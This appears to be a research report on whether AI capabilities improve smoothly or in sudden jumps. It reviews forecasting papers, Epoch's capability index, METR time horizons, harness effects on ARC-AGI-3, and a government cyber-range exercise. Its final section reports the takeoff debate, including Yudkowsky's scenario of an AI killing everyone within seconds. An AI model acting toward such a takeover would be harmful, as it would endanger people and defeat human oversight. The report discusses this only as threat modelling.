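Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments are better for choosing between two model designs than for predicting an exact loss. If the training text stays the same, the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach the matching abilities, even if nobody can say what those abilities will be. This inference no longer holds if the developer changes the text.

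### Errors in the predicted score

Predicting a score from loss is harder, partly because models with the same loss can differ in ability. Training after the main run adds more variation, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites it as a reason models with similar compute can perform very differently.

In their 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to existing results and found a predictable trend on only 39 percent of tasks. Forecasting new results is harder, because a curve can fit the known points well and still miss the next one.

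Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues traced to the probabilities of the wrong options. Here is an invented example with four models of increasing size and a question with four options:

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of strongest wrong option | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 30% | Wrong |
| Second | 28% | 40% | Wrong |
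| Third | 36% | 48% | Wrong |
| Largest | 44% | 40% | Right |

The probability of the right option rises by 8 points from each model to the next, but the answer stays wrong until the last model. A developer could therefore forecast that probability perfectly and still not know when the answer will change.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts of a large model appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training text. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

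OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group, it forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. The published chart shows a close match for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

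These were forecasts of continued improvement, not of a jump from zero. The method needed problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30 percent, but their average pass rate is 50 percent rather than 30. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, compute or training method, so outsiders can't repeat the forecasts.

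OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the solved examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. For instance, a bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $50 and a 10 percent chance of losing $100 gains $35 on average, so taking it was the right decision even if the person lost.

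The task came from a contest to find tests on which larger models do worse. A model that picks up the pattern "a win means yes" from the examples will get the test questions wrong, and earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### Counting very rare successes

One way to forecast a jump is to look for progress too small for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method in which a model answers the same question repeatedly until it has been right once or twice. If the second correct answer comes on the 5,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 2 in 5,000, or 0.04 percent. The researchers gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts.

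They assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law, which leads, much like the p^L formula, to

success rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α depend on the task. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the models up to 1.5 billion, and used it to forecast the largest. Their most detailed method fitted each question separately and also used the loss on the correct answers.

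| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first forecast, which missed by 0.05 percent of the actual value, but the last forecast missed by 19 percent. A simpler fit to the average for each test missed by 9 to 21 percent, though it did better than the detailed method on Emoji Movie. The success rates are also low, so the table shows that the method can track slow early progress, but not that it can predict performance after a jump.

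The formula failed on another set of tasks, in which models had to follow unusual patterns shown in the prompt. On five of the eight tasks, improvement sped up with size more than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several circuits for the same task and come to rely on a different one as it grows. An invented example with two circuits, where N is in billions, shows why this would ruin a forecast:

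| Parameters | First circuit, e^(−7N^(−0.1)) | Second circuit, e^(−10N^(−0.5)) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.015% | Almost 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.005% |
| 10 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 billion | 1.2% | 37% |

A forecaster who tests models with up to 1 billion parameters sees almost only the first circuit's effect, and predicts a success rate of about 1 percent at 100 billion. The second circuit raises the actual rate to 37 percent. Hu and colleagues found that curves based on two circuits fitted their results better, but they didn't look inside the models to check whether the circuits existed. They also point out that PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

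### Fine-tuning the small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast a jump using only models that were still near chance. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models can reveal the ability. More fine-tuning examples move the starting point further:

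E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted numbers. If k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, with natural logarithms, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.16, those with 1,000 at 2.05 and those with 100 at 1.93. Extending the curve to five examples, the number in a typical prompt, gives 1.78 for a model without fine-tuning.

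The team fitted the formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find where scores actually began to rise. The forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the actual points on all four tasks. The team also left later copies out of the fit to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model past the jump had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a grammar test called CoLA, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

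Those distances are less impressive given the allowed error. By Kaplan and colleagues' fit, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute, so a forecast that barely counted as a success could be off by about as much as the distance it was meant to cover. Many forecasts were much closer than that.

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they couldn't check, because they had no Llama 2 model large enough. On APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, all three of Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero, including the largest, with 70 billion parameters. The team predicted that a larger model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

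### Combining many developers' models

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families. These families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so their scores are scattered when plotted against it. The team instead started from each model's scores on eight common benchmarks and found that three weighted combinations of these scores captured about 97 percent of the variation between models. Within each family, the most important combination rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

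To forecast scores on a new task, they used an S-shaped curve that converts these three numbers into a score. They fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and tested it on the 30 others. On word unscrambling and questions in Persian, two tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the forecasts were much better than those based on compute. For two arithmetic tasks, the team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores.

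With this many models, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. The same approach also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models with maths problems. On two benchmarks for agents, which have to complete tasks over many steps, it accurately predicted GPT-4's scores from those of weaker models. The agent predictions were tested on very few models, since the team held out only the top 10 percent on each benchmark.

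Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well, but each one used the new model's scores on the common benchmarks, which nobody can measure until the model exists. To make the forecast before training, a developer would also have to predict those scores from compute, and any error in them would carry into the forecast. The curves are still useful for estimating how a finished model will do on a test that is expensive to run.

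### Separating easy and hard questions

A flat average can hide trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and divided the questions in each benchmark by difficulty. On hard questions, performance fell with size and then rose. On easy ones, it rose, dipped and then rose again. Invented scores show how this produces a jump:

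| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Third | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Largest | 65 | 35 | 50 |

As with hindsight neglect, a model can get worse at a task by learning part of it before the rest. For example, one hard MMLU question asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "not", and 18 percent to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy".

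Some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo called a question hard if the models below the jump did badly on it. If the smallest of those models score near chance and the larger ones choose some options more consistently, the questions on which they consistently choose the wrong option will end up in the hard group. That group's scores will then fall as these models get larger, even if its questions have nothing else in common.

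Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, BIG-bench arithmetic and the questions in Persian, this predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve. But they used the complete results to choose the point where each jump began, and then fitted their curves to the models below it. A forecaster working in advance wouldn't know where that point was. The curve for easy questions was also a fifth-degree polynomial, which can turn sharply upwards or downwards just beyond the data.

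### Giving the small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead of changing the models. They showed a model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. A third method combined the model's prediction for each token with that of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Even models that scored almost nothing on the original test improved smoothly as the hints got stronger.

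The team then fitted a single S-shaped curve to compute and hint strength, with a flat section for models still at the bottom. In this formula, strengthening the hint has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If revealing another tenth of the solution had the same effect as doubling compute, for example, a small model's results with a tenth revealed would indicate how a model with twice the compute should do without hints.

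The main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models in twelve sizes. With hints from the stronger model, results from models trained with up to 10^20 operations were enough to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points. The actual score was 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main results, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

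Van Adrichem and colleagues' Delphi forecasts were also more accurate when they averaged runs with different seeds. The average error was 3.3 points with several runs at most model sizes, compared with 10.2 points with only one run per size. The largest model had only one run, so its score of 25.9 percent might have been unusually high or low. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 operations scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, so at most two sizes could show the rise that the method was meant to predict.

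*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learned to forecast from the records of openly available models, using their past accuracy and their losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. An average over so many tasks can be low even if the forecasts miss a few large jumps.

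### Forecasts made in advance and in hindsight

A forecaster who already has the larger model's score can try several formulas and report the one that works, even without meaning to. The table compares how far each forecast extrapolated and when it was tested.

| Forecast | Distance from the models in the fit | Timing of the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval | At least 1,000 times the compute | Registered before training ended |
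| Hu and colleagues | 1.6 times the parameters, about 2.6 times the compute | Before training, according to the abstract |
| Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Hindsight |
| Ruan and colleagues | From the compute of a 7-billion-parameter model to models with up to 405 billion parameters | Curves published in advance, but they need the new model's other scores |
| Wu and Lo | From models below the jump to those above it | Hindsight, with the start of the jump already known |
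| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi | 1,000 times the compute | Hindsight |

OpenAI's forecast is the strongest test of long-range prediction, but the small models it used could already solve the problems. Snell et al. and van Adrichem et al. studied the harder case, in which small models scored near zero, but neither team registered a forecast that a later model's results confirmed.

The choice of tasks also made their results look better. Snell and colleagues tested their method on four tasks where they knew the larger models had improved. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any combination of benchmark and model family in which every model scored zero. Both studies therefore measured how well a method could locate a jump that happened, but not how often it would predict one that never came. A developer would need to know this false-alarm rate before delaying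 a training run because of a forecast that a dangerous ability would appear.

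## Have frontier models improved smoothly or in jumps since 2023?

Most of the forecasts above were about families of similar models in several sizes. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, rarely come in such families. A new release usually differs from the last one in training method, data, tools and thinking time as well as size, so a jump in capability between them doesn't prove that scaling caused it.

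### How Epoch's index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI links the benchmarks using models tested on more than one of them. If the same models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, B is harder. Epoch AI can then place a new model on the scale even if it has been tested only on B.

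The method comes from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from published results. The scale has no maximum and no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

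The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks with a = 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score if difficulty is 140 | Score if difficulty is 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

Capability rises by 10 points in every row, but the score on the harder benchmark barely moves at first and later climbs 38 points from one row to the next. So the index can rise steadily while scores on individual tests jump. Combining so many benchmarks also hides a jump on any one of them, much as the average loss hides a jump on addition problems.

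### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table shows how the highest score has changed, omitting a few models that held the record briefly. The scores come from Epoch AI, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That analysis uses a slightly different edition of the index.

| Model | Release | Index | Gain over the row above |
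|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
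| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | About 3.5 |

The two largest steps came in late 2024. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day in September, and they scored 6.6 and 5.8 points above the previous record. The full o1 added 6.0 points in December. No other step through Claude Fable 5 clearly exceeds the uncertainty in the scores. For example, Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so its gain of 0.8 points could easily be noise.

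The o1 models were the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training continued to improve, but more slowly. GPT-4.5, released two months after o1, scored 137.6, about 5 points lower than o1. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

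Two models of the same size can differ by nearly as much as either of the o1 steps. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and in Epoch's data the "Thinking" version scored 144.8 and the "Instruct" version 139.0. Better data and training can also make up for a large difference in size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 116, about level with the 114 of Llama 2 with 70 billion, which Meta had released nine months earlier. The leap in late 2024 probably owed more to the new training method and longer thinking than to larger models, although outsiders can't rule out a contribution from size because OpenAI hasn't published its models' sizes.

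A series that begins with GPT-4 may also leave out the largest step. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI's previous generation, scored 113, which is 13 points below GPT-4. Scale is a more plausible cause of this step, because compute increased greatly from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but again it wasn't the only thing that changed.

### A change of slope or a break?

Over a longer period, which includes less certain estimates going back to December 2021, Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This is a lasting change of slope, not a break, which would be a sudden step up after which progress might continue at the old speed.

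A faster rate of improvement and a one-time jump can look the same for a while. Suppose the index stands at 130 and has been rising by 6 points a year. If its rate rises to 14 points a year, it will reach 144 after one year and 158 after two. If it instead jumps 8 points overnight and then keeps rising by 6 a year, it will also reach 144 after one year, but only 150 after two.

The actual record was 130 in June 2024, 147.5 a year later and 162.5 the year after that. The second year's gain of 15 points is far above the old rate of 8 points a year, so the slope did change. The first year's gain was slightly larger, at 17.5 points, and 12.7 of those came by December, which suggests a step around the o1 models on top of the faster trend. At the old rate, the gain over those six months would have been about 4 points. The o1 models can therefore reasonably be called a discontinuity, although the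 extra gain of about 9 points equals roughly a year of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI also compared several types of curve by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (explained below) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On all three, a pair of separate straight lines did best. Because separate lines don't have to meet, this result doesn't show how much of the change was a jump and how much was a steeper slope.

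The exact date is uncertain too. Epoch AI places the index's acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A method that fits a line with a single bend to data containing a step can put the bend too early, because the line has to start climbing before the step to pass near the points on both sides. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach behind the index, offers a way to detect rapid accelerations. Epoch AI acknowledges that its test assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

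### What the index can miss

Equal gains on the index aren't necessarily equal gains in ability, because the size of a point depends on the formula and the choice of benchmarks. Under the formula above, only a model with infinite capability would be expected to score 100 percent, so the calculation has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140, replacing it with 99 percent would give a capability of 163, while 99.9 percent would give 174.5. Other benchmarks would dilute this effect, but it could still matter for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

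In 2026 Epoch began calculating the index with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the new version depends on how Epoch handles perfect scores. A small increase at the top of the index is therefore less certain than the large ones of late 2024.

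Models can also improve at different rates in different fields, which a single score doesn't show. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on a software engineering index, below the 167 of the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1. Whether Astra counts as a step forward depends on which field a user cares about.

Newer models have since overtaken Astra. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two models lead Epoch's index. She also tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

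### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

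*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure:

1. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software.
2. They ran each model about eight times on every task.
3. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

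By this measure, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later fits by METR, collected by Dror Poleg, give a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The horizon grows almost fourfold in a year at the slower rate and about sevenfold at the faster one.

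A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, though it curves sharply upward on a linear axis in hours. A shorter doubling time makes the straight line steeper. Epoch AI estimates that the slope increased by 40 percent in October 2024, close to when the o1 models appeared. Its *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified the software around the models for o1 and o1-preview, so their results may not be perfectly comparable with those of earlier models.

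Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Globaia reports that the horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, but that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. A strong model fails few of the available tasks, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond most of the data.

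Suppose a model succeeds on 85 percent of four-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks take eight hours. The estimated horizon depends heavily on the result for those longer tasks:

| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 12 hours |
| 70% | 15.5 hours |
| 75% | 26.5 hours |

If there were 20 eight-hour tasks, one extra success would add 5 percentage points to the success rate. Going from 14 successes to 15 would raise the estimated horizon by 11 hours, which is more than the whole horizon of most earlier models. An apparent jump at the top of the chart could therefore come from one task. Poleg's series ends in April 2026, so it can't show whether later models such as GPT-6 Astra broke the trend.

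The pace may have changed again since then. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 that progress at the company had about doubled in speed. METR added that it would like the public to have to rely far less on its judgment, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a public series of test results.

### From under 1 percent to over 60 on ARC-AGI-3

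Scores on some individual benchmarks have moved much more abruptly than either of these measures. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent. The table compares scores on ARC Prize's own harness, the software that supplies a model's memory and instructions during the test, with scores on Epoch's index. The later ARC-AGI-3 results come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and Strands Agents, which develops software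 for AI agents.

| Model | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 62.7% |

The first three models' results didn't predict the later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out 15 days apart in July. They scored within a point of each other on the index but more than 22 points apart on the games, so models with similar general capability can score very differently on a particular test.

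The size of Astra's jump depends on the unit. Astra scored 33 points higher than Opus 5 had about six weeks earlier, and ARC Prize calls it "a noticeable step-function change". If we convert the scores into odds, as in Epoch's formula, the odds rose about 17-fold from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol, fivefold from there to Opus 5, and fourfold from Opus 5 to Astra, which makes Astra's step the smallest of the three. The conversion is rough because the score measures efficiency and isn't a simple share of correct answers.

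The games may also make scores rise suddenly. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model "understands" how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected it to need many more actions. A model's score on any one game is therefore likely to be either very low or quite high, much as with all-or-nothing scoring, and the average jumps if many games become solvable at the same time.

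### The same model on different harnesses

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and published both results on the same day. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, 37 points more than its best result with the standard harness. The model's parameters were identical in both tests, so neither scale nor training can explain the difference.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its researchers noticed that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. The researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise a long history instead of losing its beginning. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth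 as much text.

OpenAI benefits from settings that raise its scores, and it argues that evaluations should match the way people use its products. ARC Prize wants a simple harness that treats every company's models alike. Both aims are reasonable, but scores show a meaningful trend only if the harness stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

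Thinking time also affects scores, but how much depends on the harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum. It scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, so more thinking didn't always help. On the Provider Adapter, every setting scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. A chart could therefore show almost any improvement from Opus 5 to Astra, or a decline, depending on the settings.

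Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right, a model from July could already solve nearly all the games with suitable software. Much of the apparent leap to Astra's 99.9 percent would then come from better ways of using models rather than from improvements in the models themselves.

### Steps completed and exercises finished

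The choice of measure can create a jump between two releases, as in an exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A model has to complete 32 steps in a simulated computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

The apparent leap from getting halfway to finishing could reflect a difference of only about one percentage point in the success rate per step. The average number of steps includes partial progress, which the number of finished attempts leaves out. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that success on one doesn't affect the next, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. By the p^L formula, a model that finishes 30 percent of its attempts has a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3 percent per step. A model that averages 16 steps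 has a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step and should finish about 22 percent of its attempts.

These assumptions are doubtful, however. Some steps are probably much harder than others. If one model always gets stuck on step 17, it will average 16 steps and never finish, while a model that gets past that step might complete many more at once. Steps also depend on each other, as the digits of a sum do, and something a model learns early can make later steps easier. And if a model can retry a failed step or find another route, it could finish 30 percent of attempts with a much lower success rate per try at each step.

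Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the completion rate precisely. With 3 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, which corresponds to a success rate of 92 to 99 percent per step. To tell whether Mythos Preview made a sudden advance, researchers would need to compare both models on the same measure and see at which steps each one failed.

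## Can smooth progress still have sudden effects?

An ability can improve steadily and still have sudden effects if its usefulness depends on passing a threshold. The threshold may be the performance of the person or tool that a machine would replace, or the minimum reliability needed for anyone to use the results.

Suppose a person does a task for $50. A program does it for almost nothing, but each failure costs $1,000 to fix. At 94 percent reliability, failures cost an average of $60 per task, so the employer keeps the person. At 96 percent, they cost $40, and the employer switches to the program. The employer's decision works like a pass-or-fail metric, except that prices set the cutoff rather than a researcher. Costs vary from task to task, though, so a whole economy would switch gradually unless many tasks had similar cutoffs.

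### Horses and chess engines

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, argues in an essay about horses that steady progress can have sudden effects. He says engines improved steadily for 200 years after the steam engine was invented in about 1700, with no effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Even this drop was spread over two decades, at about 11 percent a year. Most of the cars and tractors that replaced horses also ran on petrol or diesel rather than steam, so the steady improvement in engines includes a change of technology.

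His other example is chess. Jones says that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent. The Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. A player rated 382 points below the opponent has an expected score of 10 percent, and a player rated 382 points above has an expected score of 90 percent. A program that gains 50 points a year would take about 15 years to gain the roughly 763 points between those two ratings. In ten years it would gain 500 points, which is only enough to go from 19 to 81 percent.

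The historical ratings also suggest about 15 years. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against each other. The table applies the formula to the association's highest-rated program and a grandmaster rated 2600.

| End of year | Best program's rating | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 99.6% |
| 1993 | 2235 | 89% |
| 1997 | 2418 | 74% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 49% |
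| 2003 | 2791 | 25% |
| 2007 | 2935 | 13% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 3% |

By these ratings, the grandmaster was already about level with the best program in 2000. Ratings from games between programs may not match human ratings exactly, but the association calibrated its list against human players that year. Jones's timing is therefore off, but his main point holds. The 604 points that programs gained between 1984 and 1993 lowered the grandmaster's expected score by only about 11 percentage points, while the next 372 points lowered it by 40.

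*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found no jump in these ratings equal to ten years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years. That year a new program, Deep Rybka 3, reached the top of the list just as the association began testing on much faster computers, so some of the jump came from the change in hardware.

How suddenly a machine seems to overtake people also depends on which people it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. AI Impacts' summary of similar studies (2020) gives over 30 years for Go, but only three years for image classifiers to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

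Better software could also have produced a jump on existing computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, a much later program, with less computing power. It estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at world-champion level on a 1997 home computer, about nine years before the programs actually available reached that level on home computers. But programmers improve Stockfish by running thousands of test games on modern machines, so they might not have been able to write it in 1997.

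### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

Thresholds are central to a dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff by economic growth. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than normal economic growth. It could also count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

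Christiano argues that before anyone has AI powerful enough to double world output in a year, people will have somewhat weaker AI that already speeds up growth a great deal. He thinks the gap will probably be years. In a passage quoted in his debate with Yudkowsky, he says AI would therefore have a larger effect on the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. But he still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

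Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to the essay in a 2021 discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano. He considers it most likely that the economy will grow at about 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He accepts that weaker systems will come first, and points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, a pile of uranium almost could. But he rejects the assumption that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have at least 10 percent of the effect.

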